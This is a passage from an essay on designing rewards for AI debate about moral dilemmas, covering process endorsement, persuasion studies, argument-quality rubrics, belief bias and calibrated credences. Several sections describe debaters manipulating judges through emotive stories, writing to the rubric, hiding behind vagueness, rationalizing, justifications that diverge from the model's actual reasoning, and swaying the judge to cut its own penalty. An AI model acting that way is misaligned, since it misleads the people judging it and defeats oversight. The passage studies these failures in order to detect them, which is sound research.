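A judge's disapproval of how their mind was changed is more informative than their approval. If a judge objects to a story that has just changed their mind, the story at least didn't also persuade them to approve of it. This is a reason to use process endorsement only to reduce the credit A gets from the verdict, never to add to it, as the formula above does.

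### Asking the earlier self, an outsider or the opponent

One reply to the objection is to ask for the judge's approval before the debate, when neither debater has influenced them. But the judge could then reject any change that conflicts with their existing views, and a judge who approves in advance may still disapprove later. Derek, another of Carroll and colleagues' characters, wants above all to be a poet, but if an AI system encouraged him to become one, he would hate the life.

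The veto does less harm if the developer asks about methods rather than conclusions. Before the debate, the judge could say whether they would accept being moved by statistics, expert opinion, stories about individuals or appeals to their character, without knowing which side will use them. But debaters could then disguise tricks as methods the judge has accepted. There is some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when a doctor says that 90% survive than that 10% die. A judge who has approved the use of statistics would have allowed either wording.

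The developer could also require approval both before and after the debate and use the lower number. If the judge's approval of stories was 0.3 before and 0.9 after, A would earn 0.08 + 0.22 × 0.3, or about 0.15. Carroll and colleagues study a similar rule for AI assistants, which may act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as inaction. In Bob's case, and perhaps in many real ones, only inaction meets this condition. That is a serious drawback for an assistant that people want help from. It matters less for a debate score, because the judge can still change their mind and the developer only withholds some of the reward.

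Another option is to ask someone whom the debate didn't persuade. If they approve of A's story, it can't be because the story changed their view of the case. But people who still answer no after reading A's case may object to anything that persuades others to answer yes. The developer can test for this by showing some outsiders A's story and others an equally vivid story in which B describes the family at the bedside. If people object only to the story for the side they reject, they are judging the conclusion.

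Outsiders also have to read the story to judge whether it was fair, and it may move them too. A summary would protect them, but might leave out whatever made the story unfair. A developer who relies on outsiders also replaces the judge's standards with theirs, which removes part of the reason for using process endorsement.

The last reply fits debate best, because it gives the job to the opponent. B can point out that A spent 90 of its 200 words on the woman's children and never explained why having children gives her a stronger claim to the machine. If B does this during the debate, the judge can allow for the story's influence before deciding. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, which might do something similar without an opponent.

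B gets a higher reward when the judge disapproves, even if B's explanation is wrong, so B can call any effective argument a trick. If A relies on survival figures, B can accuse it of hiding a human tragedy behind numbers.

A developer can test how much of a problem this is by instructing B, in some debates, to accuse A of a technique that A didn't use. If judges disapprove about as often as they do after accurate explanations, the criterion rewards accusations whether or not they are true. The developer can also check B's claims against the earlier comparison of transcripts. If B claims that the story changed judges' minds, but judges who never read it reach the same credence, B was wrong and can lose points. None of these checks requires an answer to the moral question, which makes this reply the most promising one. But it works only for techniques that B can recognise and the developer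 can remove from a transcript.

### Judges who don't argue back

Some causes of persuasion never appear in the transcript. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments, conducted with Jung, in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some people they were talking to an AI chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant. In fact, a language model wrote the replies in both cases, instructed to persuade people of the opposite of their initial view.

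People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many thought it couldn't hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino's explanation is that people saw little point in trying to change its mind, and that arguing less left them more open to what it said.

Other studies have produced mixed results. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), 200 people discussed or read about controversial policies in Hebrew, and their opinions shifted by similar amounts with AI and human partners. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people recognised it as an AI. But PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality* describes debates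 with GPT-4 in which people shifted more if they thought their opponent was an AI. Those people were guessing, though, and a persuasive argument may have led them to guess that an AI wrote it. Tomaino and Jung avoided this problem by deciding what each person believed about the source. But their topics were everyday ones, and people may argue harder about questions such as who should get a ventilator.

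If the effect does carry over, a judge could easily miss it, because they can't remember an objection that never occurred to them. Not arguing back may even feel like keeping an open mind. Comparing transcripts won't reveal the problem, because the judges in both groups believe they are reading an AI. The developer would tell the judge, correctly, that the story about the mother moved them, and the judge would approve without learning that it moved them partly because they resisted it so little.

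Debate may reduce this problem, since B argues back even if the judge doesn't. But it could also lead judges to leave all the objections to B, and then nobody will raise an objection that matters to the judge but that B misses. When the developer has assigned the sides, judges are right to think that a debater's position is fixed, because A will defend yes whatever anyone says. Arguing with A can still help judges find out what they think.

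A developer could ask half the judges to write down their own objections to each side before giving a credence. If these judges move by 0.20 on average and the others move by 0.30, about a third of the others' movement depended on not stopping to write down objections. The developer could include this in the explanation, so that judges can say whether they endorse that influence too.

### Whether to approve of one patient's story

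Now return to the judge who has learned that the story of the waiting mother accounts for 0.22 of their 0.30 rise.

They could reasonably approve. Before the debate, they had pictured the patient on the ventilator and the doctor's hand on the switch, but had thought of the second patient only as a survival probability. The story made them see that someone would die from waiting, too, which they already knew but hadn't given much weight. If that weight was too low, the story corrected an error that more statistics might not have.

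Judges could also reasonably disapprove. Any patient waiting for the machine would have raised the same moral question, but A picked a mother of two. The developer could test her effect by replacing her with a bad-tempered man who has no family and the same chance of survival. If his story raises the average credence by only 0.05, most of the original effect came from details about the woman rather than from the fact that somebody was waiting.

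According to the philosopher Robert Noggle, one way to manipulate people is to make them pay too much attention to something less relevant to their choice. Whether A did this depends on how relevant the woman's children are. Judges who think parents of young children have a stronger claim to treatment will say that A drew attention to something important, while those who think hospitals should treat every life equally will say that A exploited their sympathy. Judges would therefore have to settle part of the ventilator question before deciding whether the story was manipulative.

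If the first judge's approval is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1, A earns about 0.28 from the first and 0.10 from the second, even though the same story had the same effect on both. Both judges understand what happened to them, but their approval reflects their moral views, as their verdicts do, so the developer can't treat it as a neutral check on whether A argued fairly.

A judge who disapproves may still have good reasons to answer yes. Suppose the second judge tries to put the woman's children out of mind and settles on 0.60. The judges who never read the story ended at 0.48 on average. The 0.12 difference could be influence from the story that the judge failed to set aside, or what the judge rightly learned from it about waiting.

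## Scoring the quality of the argument apart from its conclusion

Judges' moral views affected how they scored the story of the waiting mother, even though the developer had asked only how it changed their minds. A developer could try to keep those views out of the scores by asking how well each side argued. The judge would then check whether A's reasons support A's conclusion and B's reasons support B's, without having to say whether the hospital may take the ventilator. The side that argued better gets the higher reward, much as an examiner can give a high mark to an essay whose conclusion they reject.

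The criterion is meant to measure how careful the reasoning is, in the hope that careful reasoning leads to better moral views more often than careless reasoning does. Nobody can check that directly, but judges can check some parts of an argument without knowing the right answer.

### Three conditions and a set of questions

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, built a scoring method for moral questions from two ideas in the theory of argument. One is the philosopher Trudy Govier's set of conditions for a good argument. The premises must be acceptable (reasonable to believe), relevant (bearing on the conclusion) and together sufficient (enough reason to accept the conclusion). Irrelevant premises can't be sufficient, but acceptable and relevant premises can still be insufficient. For example, a judge may agree that the waiting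 patient has better odds, and that this matters, without thinking that it settles who should get the machine.

The other idea is the argumentation scheme, which comes from Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno. A scheme is a common pattern of reasoning, such as an argument from analogy, from expert opinion or from consequences. Each scheme has critical questions about the points where such arguments tend to fail. For example, someone who relies on an expert has to show that the expert knows the subject, and someone who uses an analogy has to address the differences between the two cases.

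The objections a debater has to answer depend on which argument it chooses. The judge doesn't need a list of correct moral considerations. An argument from consequences and an argument from rights can both score well.

### One argument about the ventilator

Suppose A argues that a hospital exists to save lives, that moving the machine would probably save a life, and that the hospital should therefore move it. Walton calls this pattern value-based practical reasoning, because it goes from a value and a goal to an action that serves the goal. The judge asks A three critical questions fitted to the case and scores each answer 1 if it fails a condition, 2 if it partly meets the condition, and 3 if it fully meets the condition.

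| Critical question | A's answer | Acceptable | Relevant | Sufficient grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would moving the machine serve the goal? | The patient on it has a 10% chance of surviving. The waiting patient would have a 70% chance. | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Could the hospital serve the goal in another way? | Every other hospital in the city is full. | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Does the hospital have other aims that conflict with this one? | Saving lives has to come first. | 2 | 3 | 1 |

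The answer about other hospitals gets a 2 for grounds because A doesn't mention hospitals outside the city. The last answer gets a 1 because A gives no reason why saving lives outweighs the hospital's commitment to a patient it has begun to treat. If we convert marks of 1, 2 and 3 to 0, 0.5 and 1, the nine marks average 0.78.

B might argue from the established rule that doctors don't withdraw treatment from a patient who still needs it and hasn't agreed to the withdrawal. An obvious critical question is whether scarcity justifies an exception. If B replies only that the rule has no exceptions, it fails on grounds, as A did, and may also score 0.78. Both sides would then get a reward of zero if the developer bases rewards on the difference between the two scores.

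Both debaters lost marks mostly on the moral disagreement itself, where judges find it hardest to set aside their own views. A judge who thinks saving lives obviously comes first might give A's last answer a 3 on every condition. With the same answers, A's average would then rise from 0.78 to 0.94, and A would beat B by 0.16.

### How well models defend their verdicts

Henselmans and colleagues tested their method on 200 moral dilemmas from a benchmark called MoralChoice, using only dilemmas in which neither option is clearly better. Nine models took part in four phases:

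1. The model gave its verdict, and the researchers separated the reasoning it wrote before the verdict from the justification it gave to the reader.
2. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the main scheme in each of the two texts, usually from a list of 13, and adapted that scheme's critical questions to the dilemma.
3. The model answered the questions, once in defence of its reasoning and once in defence of its justification.
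4. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, marked every answer on Govier's conditions and then marked the defence as a whole.

The judges considered the defence as a whole sufficient if the model had dealt adequately with all the questions. They also noted whether the model held a steady position, but this didn't count towards its score.

A cell is one judge's marks for one defence. Nine models, 200 dilemmas, two texts and two judges would give 7,200 cells, but 400 were lost because GPT-5.4's reasoning was encrypted and 22 because of refusals and errors, leaving 6,778. A defence failed if it got the lowest mark on any condition, either for a single answer or overall.

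| Model | Average score | Steadiness of position | Cells with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 1.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 11.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 7.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 0.91 | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 0.91 | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.91 | 10.3% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 12.8% |
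| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 50.6% |

The two AI judges agreed in 89.6% of cases on whether a defence had failed, and people settled the other 352. Only 18.2% of cells contained a failure, so two judges who flagged that share at random would still agree about 70% of the time. The AI judges also disagreed most where there was most to judge, differing on about 29% of Claude's defences and 30% of Llama's, but on fewer than 5% of any other model's. Llama often ignored the required answer format, so part of its poor result may come from the way the researchers split up its text. Nobody compared the AI judges with human judges on the defences where the two AIs agreed.

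### Why hedged defences scored lower

Almost every failure was a failure to give sufficient grounds, either in a single answer or across the whole defence. Relevance failures stayed below 0.5% for every model, and few defences rested on unreasonable claims. Giving enough reason for a conclusion is harder for current models than staying relevant and reasonable, particularly on dilemmas that the researchers chose because both options have something in their favour.

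Defences with weak grounds were about as long as those with strong grounds, with medians of 738 and 767 words, but hedging was more common in the weaker defences. Words such as "might" and "perhaps" appeared about 13 times per thousand words in defences with weak grounds and 9 times in the rest. Phrases such as "I think" or "unclear" appeared in 34% of the defences that scored low on overall sufficiency, compared with 18% of the others.

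Henselmans and colleagues conclude that models usually weaken their claims under questioning but seldom abandon them. For example, a model might first say that the hospital should move the machine. When the judge asks about the patient already on it, the model might say that this could depend on what the family wants. The claim now covers fewer cases, so the original argument no longer supports everything the model first said.

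The scores don't distinguish a model that is dodging the question from one that has noticed a real difficulty. Claude expressed doubt in its defences at twice the rate of the other models and had the highest failure rate, though some doubt seems appropriate on these dilemmas. Debaters trained on these scores would probably learn to drop the word "might" whether or not they had reason to be sure. Judges would have to score stated confidence separately to prevent this.

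Henselmans and colleagues point out that the setting also matters. Their models were defending a verdict to nobody in particular, but someone who owes a patient's family an explanation can narrow a claim to help reach agreement. A debate, like their test, tends to reward the side that doesn't change its position.

### Justifications and the reasoning before them

For all eight models with readable reasoning, the justification the model wrote for a reader stood up to questioning slightly worse than the reasoning it wrote while deciding. The reasoning scored higher by 0.035 on the acceptability of single answers, 0.027 on their grounds and 0.023 on overall sufficiency.

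Henselmans and colleagues suggest that models leave difficulties and trade-offs out of what they show users, although judges look for these when assessing grounds. The design of the test may also explain some of the gap. A model defending its reasoning could see both texts, while a model defending its justification could see only the justification. The reasoning was also usually longer, but length doesn't seem to be the cause. For Claude, the judges scored a summary of the reasoning, which scored higher than the justification despite being shorter.

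The kind of argument often changed too. The reasoning and the justification used the same scheme on only 58% to 80% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications, perhaps because a concrete outcome is easier to defend in a few lines. So a model's reasoning may favor leaving the ventilator where it is because of a duty to the first patient, while its justification to the judge is that moving it would damage public trust in hospitals. A judge who marks only the speech could give a high score to an argument that had little to do with the model's decision.

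### Who writes the rubric

Instead of critical questions, a developer could give judges a rubric, a list of things that a good argument about the case should contain. The scores then depend heavily on who wrote the list. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) examines MoReBench, a benchmark for which professional philosophers wrote rubrics for moral dilemmas. An AI judge decides whether a model's analysis meets each criterion. Thirteen models averaged 70.9 out of 100, which some researchers had taken as a sign of weak moral reasoning.

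The benchmark's own instructions required each criterion to be something most good answers would include, whatever line of argument they took. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria against that rule and Gemini 3.1 Pro review its rewrites. They reworded 5,043 of the criteria, or 44%. When the same judge marked the same answers again, the average rose to 89.3, and every model gained between 16.8 and 20.8 points.

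They also found 5,181 pairs of criteria, one written by a philosopher and one by a model, that made the same or nearly the same moral point. The judge ruled that the same answers met the philosophers' criteria 81.4% of the time and the models' criteria 89.4% of the time. The philosophers had often added a condition, such as requiring a solution to be both suitable and humane, or had combined two points in one criterion.

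Zhu and Lazar read this as good news about the models, but it is awkward for a developer who wants to train debaters. The looser rubric isn't obviously better, and two of the models being scored helped write it. It also separates good answers from mediocre ones less well. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, met 4,013 of the 4,581 reworded criteria that earned points, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6.

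Models and philosophers also disagree about which criteria belong in a rubric. Among the criteria that only one group thought of, models wrote 829 about uncertainty and the limits of one's perspective, while philosophers wrote 285. The counts for consequences, harms and benefits were nearly equal, at 878 for models and 917 for philosophers. A debater trained on the models' rubrics would learn to talk more about uncertainty, which the judges in the other study seemed to mark down.

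Zhu and Lazar concede that rubric scoring can't test whether an answer commits a logical fallacy or whether its recommendation fits its main argument. Even with a good rubric, A could mention the family, the doctors, the precedent and the waiting patient in the ventilator debate, meet every criterion, and still draw a conclusion that doesn't follow.

### Why judges prefer arguments they agree with

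The belief bias that worried Irving and colleagues is strong. *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* reports a study that measured people's beliefs about eight claims and had them rate arguments like those on social media.

According to PsyPost's *people struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, agreeing with the conclusion affected ratings in these experiments about three times as much as the quality of the argument did. Whether people stated their beliefs before or after rating the arguments made no apparent difference.

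People's politics also affect how they judge whether an argument is logically valid. In *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019) gave people short arguments whose conclusions either followed from the premises or didn't. Liberals and conservatives both tended to miss errors in arguments for their own side and to see errors in valid arguments for the other.

Edwards and Smith (1996) suggest this happens because people automatically search their memory for evidence against an argument that contradicts their beliefs, but not against one they agree with. A judge who opposes taking the ventilator will quickly think of doctors who gave up on a patient too early, but may never look for the weak points in B's case.

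Choosing open-minded judges probably won't solve the problem. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* reviews studies in which people who scored high on open-mindedness favoured their own side about as much as everyone else, although they were less prone to most other biases. Recruiting equal numbers of judges who lean each way and averaging their scores is more promising. If leaning yes adds 0.10 to A's score and leaning no takes 0.10 away, the effects cancel. They won't cancel fully if one group holds its view more strongly.

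Some of this favouritism may also be reasonable. *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation* presents a model in which, under certain conditions, a person who follows the rules of probability will rate arguments for their own view more highly. In the ventilator case, for example, suppose A's argument has a medical premise about the patients' chances and a moral premise that hospitals should always put a machine where it is most likely to save a life. If both are true, the hospital may take the ventilator. A consistent judge therefore can't be more confident in the two premises together than in the conclusion.

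The judge's credence in yes before the debate is 0.40. If they are 95% sure of the medical premise, their credence in the moral premise can be at most 0.45. A judge who starts at 0.90 and is equally sure of the medical premise can give the moral premise up to 0.95. Neither judge has made a mistake, but they should give A different marks for acceptability.

The argument also doesn't determine which belief the judge should change. Someone who finds the moral premise attractive and the conclusion repugnant can accept the conclusion or give up the premise. Philosophers do both, and giving up the premise is often as sensible as accepting the conclusion. The same is true of B's argument for the opposite conclusion, so a judge can find both arguments valid, doubt a premise in each, and reach no verdict about the ventilator.

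### When judges think a machine wrote it

Judges may also react to who they think wrote an argument. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, collected answers to 60 scenarios from people and from two old GPT-3.5 models. Some scenarios were everyday choices, and others were dilemmas such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five. Other people then guessed whether a person or an AI had written each answer and said whether they agreed with its verdict and its justification. In all, 230 people took part.

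On the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, people agreed more with the AI's answers than with the human ones, though this was clear only for the newer of the two models. But in every kind of scenario, they agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, whoever had written them. When the researchers shortened the older model's answers and added typing errors, people became worse at recognizing them as AI-written, but they still agreed more with answers they believed were human.

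Unlike Tomaino and Jung's participants, Garcia and colleagues' participants guessed the source of an answer, so disliking the answer may have influenced their guess. Garcia and colleagues also combined agreement with the verdict and agreement with the justification into one score, so their results don't measure argument quality alone.

Judges in an AI debate know that both sides are machines, so a general dislike of AI arguments would lower both scores equally, but the dislike could still be stronger for one side's arguments. In this study, words such as "lives" and "save" predicted disagreement, and Garcia and colleagues suggest that people expect an AI to weigh costs and benefits. A can hardly make its case without those words, while B can talk about promises and care.

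### Polish and writing to the rubric

People who don't know the source of an argument can judge it too generously. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni and Fernandes, 2024), adults rated moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without knowing which was which. They rated GPT-4's as more intelligent, trustworthy and virtuous. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this to style and notes that the human answers came from university undergraduates. A developer could adapt the jargon test to check whether judges are rewarding polish.

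The moral debates that Carro and colleagues ran in 2025 raise a different worry, about sincerity. For each of the 145 questions, they took three arguments a model had written for its own view and three it had written against that view. GPT-5 compared the arguments in pairs without being told which model had written them or what that model believed. It rated the arguments against the model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported with evidence. Those arguments also attacked the opponent more. Yet models won more debates when they defended their own views.

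Carro and colleagues wonder whether models, like people who lie, produce more elaborate stories when they argue against their beliefs, though they doubt how far the comparison with human psychology holds. Alternatively, a model may need more evidence to defend the harder side, while the easier side wins without it. In either case, under self-play, a reward for the verdict would tend to favour the side the model believes, and a reward for quality would favour the side it doesn't. GPT-5 was the only rater, and human judges might have disagreed with it.

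Quality scores may reward skilled rationalization, which means building a good case for a conclusion chosen on other grounds. A debater with an assigned side has to do that anyway. But if the scores do reward it, training on them would make the model better at it, and the skill would carry over to when a user wants to know the model's real reasons for doing something.

Debaters can also tailor their speeches to the rubric. If judges give a point for considering the family, A can add half a sentence about the family to every speech. Critical questions are harder to prepare for because they depend on the argument, and Henselmans and colleagues found no scheme that was clearly easier to defend than the others. A debater could still learn to answer the standard questions confidently. To detect this, a developer could also score the debates on a rubric that other people wrote and that isn't used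 in training, and check whether the two scores diverge over time.

### Contradictions and false premises

Whether a debater contradicts itself or rests its case on a false factual claim depends little on the judge's moral view. Henselmans and colleagues propose their method as a minimum filter for these failures, because a contradictory defence is unsound however eloquent it is. In their data, all 144 cells in which a model contradicted itself or abandoned its argument also failed on overall sufficiency.

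In the ventilator debate, A might say in its first turn that only the chance of survival should decide who gets the machine, and in its third turn that the waiting patient should get it because she has two children. B can quote both sentences. Or A might claim that the first patient has no chance of survival, and B can point to the record, which gives a 10% chance. Judges who disagree about who should get the ventilator could still agree that A contradicted itself in the first case and misstated the record in the second. For each proven failure, the developer could transfer a fixed amount, say 0.20, from A's score to B's, and use another criterion for the rest of the score.

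People seem able to notice at least some of these failures. FORRT's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role on perceived argument*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, describes a follow-up experiment where people again preferred arguments for their own beliefs but still rated inconsistent arguments below good ones. Given what Gampa and colleagues found about logic and ideology, the developer should still have judges from both camps confirm each contradiction. The penalty shouldn't apply when a debater openly withdraws a claim, because that isn't a contradiction.

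The filter will seldom decide a debate. The 144 cells were only 2.1% of the total, and two competent debaters will usually both pass. The filter also can't test a moral premise such as "saving lives has to come first", because judges have no record to check it against.

Debaters could get around the filter by being vague. If A says only that survival "matters a great deal", it can bring in the children later without contradicting itself. Henselmans and colleagues cite earlier debate experiments in which dishonest debaters used vagueness to avoid committing to a position. The developer could let B ask A one direct question, such as whether anything besides survival should count, and require a yes or no answer. That would make vagueness harder, but on some moral questions it would force a debater to claim more certainty than it has.

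## Rewarding calibrated statements of moral uncertainty

A developer could let a debater state a credence, such as 0.6 that it is permissible for the hospital to take the ventilator, rather than answer yes or no, and reward it for getting that number right. The reward is meant to track whether the debater's stated confidence matches the strength of its reasons. If this worked, judges could rely more on a claim the debater gave a credence of 0.95 than on one it gave 0.6.

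The usual standard for factual questions is calibration. A debater is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence turn out to be true.

### How a scoring rule makes honesty pay

Calibration alone is a poor basis for reward. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that a model is perfectly calibrated if it always gives its own overall accuracy as its confidence. If 60 of a debater's 100 factual claims are true, it can state 0.6 confidence in each claim and be perfectly calibrated without telling the judge which claims to doubt.

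Under a proper scoring rule, people expect the best score when they state their true credence. The best-known example is the one behind the COVID-19 judges' Brier scores, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. The penalty for a claim is the squared gap between the stated credence and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A debater that says *p* when its real credence is *q* expects a penalty of

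*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The debater can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when it says what it believes. With a real credence of 0.6, it expects these penalties:

| Stated credence | Expected penalty | Cost of not saying 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The rule also rewards a debater for telling strong claims from weak ones. If 60 of 100 claims are true, a debater who gives every claim a probability of 0.6 gets an average penalty of 0.24. Another debater gives 0.9 to 50 of the claims, of which 45 are true, and 0.3 to the other 50, of which 15 are true. The two debaters are equally well calibrated, but the second one's average penalty is 0.15.

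False modesty adds almost nothing to the expected penalty in the table, because 0.5 is so close to 0.6. It would add 0.20 for a debater with a credence of 0.95 who said 0.5, but on contested moral questions most reasonable credences are nearer the middle. Other proper scoring rules have the same weakness. If the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the credence stated for the actual outcome, a debater with a credence of 0.6 raises their expected penalty by 0.31 by saying 0.9 and by only 0.02 by saying 0.5.

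### What a debater can be unsure about

To score a debater's credence in "the hospital may take the ventilator", the developer would have to know whether taking it is morally permissible. But some of the debater's uncertainty is about events whose outcomes can be observed.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, describe Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She may know every relevant fact and still not know whether she has to give the money away, because she is unsure how much she owes to distant strangers. Moral uncertainty is this doubt about values or principles rather than facts. The book represents it as credences in rival moral theories.

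A debater can also be sure of a theory but not of how it applies. For example, a debater may accept a rule against abandoning patients but be unsure whether moving a scarce machine to another patient counts as abandonment.

All of these doubts go into a single number. Suppose the debater gives a credence of 0.5 to the theory that hospitals should save the most lives, and 0.5 to the theory that they must never abandon a patient. It is 90% sure that the waiting patient has the better odds, so its credence in yes is 0.9 if the first theory is right. If the second is right, its credence in yes is 0.2, the chance that moving the machine isn't abandonment. Overall, its credence in yes is

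0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

If doctors confirmed the odds, the probability would rise only to 0.60. If the debater became 80% sure of the first moral theory, it would rise to 0.76. The developer can check the medical claim, but most of the disagreement is about which moral theory is right.

A debater's credence can also differ from its recommendation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a doctor choosing among three drugs for a skin complaint. One would relieve it without curing it. Of the other two, one would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but she can't tell which is which. She ought to prescribe the first, even though she knows it isn't the best of the three. Likewise, a debater that is 60% sure the hospital may take the ventilator could sensibly recommend leaving it, if wrongly taking it would be much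 worse than wrongly leaving it. Judges shouldn't treat that as a contradiction, and the developer should ask for the credence and the recommendation separately.

### Whether a moral credence can be calibrated

MacAskill and colleagues argue that nobody can check for moral overconfidence directly by counting how often people are right, because fundamental moral truths are necessarily true. But mathematical truths are necessary too, and someone who is 80% sure of each of many conjectures can be scored as mathematicians prove or disprove them, so necessity can't be the whole problem. Ethics also lacks agreed proofs and has few fundamental theories. Even if we knew which theories were true, a debater's credences in them would be a tiny sample.

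Rewarding calibration assumes there are moral truths. Non-cognitivists think moral judgments are more like desires than beliefs. *Attitudinal ambivalence* argues that, on this view, moral doubt is the degree to which someone holds conflicting attitudes towards the same thing. A debater could report such ambivalence sincerely or insincerely, but there would be no rate of correct answers to compare the report with.

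If there are moral truths, a debater's moral credences, including its credence in a moral theory, could together be well or badly calibrated, but the developer can't measure their calibration. If there are no moral truths, calibration in the usual sense doesn't apply.

MacAskill and colleagues suggest an indirect check for overconfidence. Someone who is 99% confident in utilitarianism and switches to egalitarianism a year later was probably overconfident. A person's credence should equal the average of the credences they expect to have later, so someone at 0.99 should expect at most a 2% chance of falling to 0.50 or lower. A developer could collect moral claims to which a model assigns a credence of 0.99, show it the best arguments on both sides, and count how many of its credences fall that far. If far more than 2% do, either the model's stated confidence was too high or it is too easily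 swayed by weak arguments. The test would miss an overconfident model that rarely changes its credences.

The book's other evidence comes from outside ethics, where people who say they are 98% certain of something are wrong about 30% of the time. MacAskill and colleagues infer that people are probably overconfident about ethics too. This is a reason to distrust a credence of 0.98, but it doesn't show what a debater should say instead.

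### Substitutes for the missing outcome

The simplest substitute is to score only the factual claims in the moral argument. If debater A states with credence 0.9 that every other hospital in the city is full, and the records show that one of them has a free ventilator, A's Brier penalty is 0.81.

People can agree on parts of a dilemma while disagreeing about the verdict. For *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators labelled 100 dilemmas. They agreed almost perfectly on what was best for the person described, with a kappa of 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. They agreed much less on which action was right, with a kappa of 0.32 to 0.36.

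Developers can already train for this kind of accuracy. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes debaters trained to give higher confidence to correct answers and lower confidence to wrong ones. It isn't clear that this training would carry over to moral premises. A debater could lower its average penalty by adding facts nobody doubts, such as that ventilators need electricity. Its opponent should therefore choose which claims to score.

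Another substitute is to check whether a debater's credences are consistent. Together, A's medical premise and its moral premise about saving lives imply that the answer is yes. If A is 95% sure of the first premise and 90% sure of the second, its credence in yes has to be at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.85. If A says 0.6, it has to change at least one of the three numbers.

Models often fail such coherence tests even on factual questions. Matta and colleagues gave a Qwen model two-step questions, sampled 16 answers to each, and measured the model's confidence as the share of answers that agreed. On 31% of questions, its confidence was higher for the whole question than for the second step alone, even though they had supplied the first step's answer when testing the second. When they prompted the model to state its confidence instead, this error appeared only about 5% of the time, but mainly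 because the stated confidence was close to 100% for almost everything. Its stated confidences in competing answers to the same question should have added up to 1 but missed that total by about 5 on average. A developer therefore needs several coherence tests, because a debater can pass one by stating the same high confidence in everything.

Passing consistency tests wouldn't make a debater's moral views right. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Gemma model to argue about dilemmas from classic novels, using the model's own comparisons of the arguments' quality. Reversing the order of the options changed the original model's verdict on 14.3% of ambiguous dilemmas and the trained model's on 6.6%. But the trained model was no better at judging. Its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it was about as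 likely as before to side with whoever told the story.

The last substitute is to treat the judge's later verdict as the outcome. Suppose A is 90% sure that the hospital may take the ventilator, but thinks there is only a 30% chance that the judge will agree a week later. A then expects a Brier penalty of 0.57 for stating its credence of 0.9, and 0.21 for stating 0.3. The Brier rule still rewards an honest forecast, but of the judge's verdict. If judges share a prejudice, training will teach debaters to state it as their own view.

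A can also influence the judge's answer. After giving a probability of 0.9, it can reduce its penalty by persuading the judge to say yes. Scoring A against the answers of people who never read the debate would prevent this, but A would still be predicting people's opinions.

### Debaters who both expect to win

A developer can sometimes detect overconfidence without knowing the outcome. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models debated six policy motions. After each of its three speeches, a model bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two chances should add up to about 100%.

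The researchers ran 60 debates in each of four conditions. In the first, different models debated each other. In the others, each model debated a copy of itself and was told that its opponent was equally capable. Bets were private except in the last condition.

| Condition | Average bet after first speech | Average bet after last speech | Debates where both sides ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
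| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Two copies, told that each had a 50% chance | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Two copies, bets visible to both | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

The models became more confident as they read more of the opposing case. Some models may have had good reason to rate themselves the better debater when they faced a different model, but not when they faced a copy of themselves. College debaters in an earlier study gave themselves a 65% chance of winning on average, so people begin with a similar bias, though their estimates varied much more than the models' did.

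These were mostly models from 2024 and early 2025. Prasad and Nguyen also couldn't tell which debater's bet was wrong in a given debate, because the AI jury was unreliable and the side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time. Confidence rose less when they told models to consider why the opponent might win, from an average of 67.0% to 70.1% during the debate.

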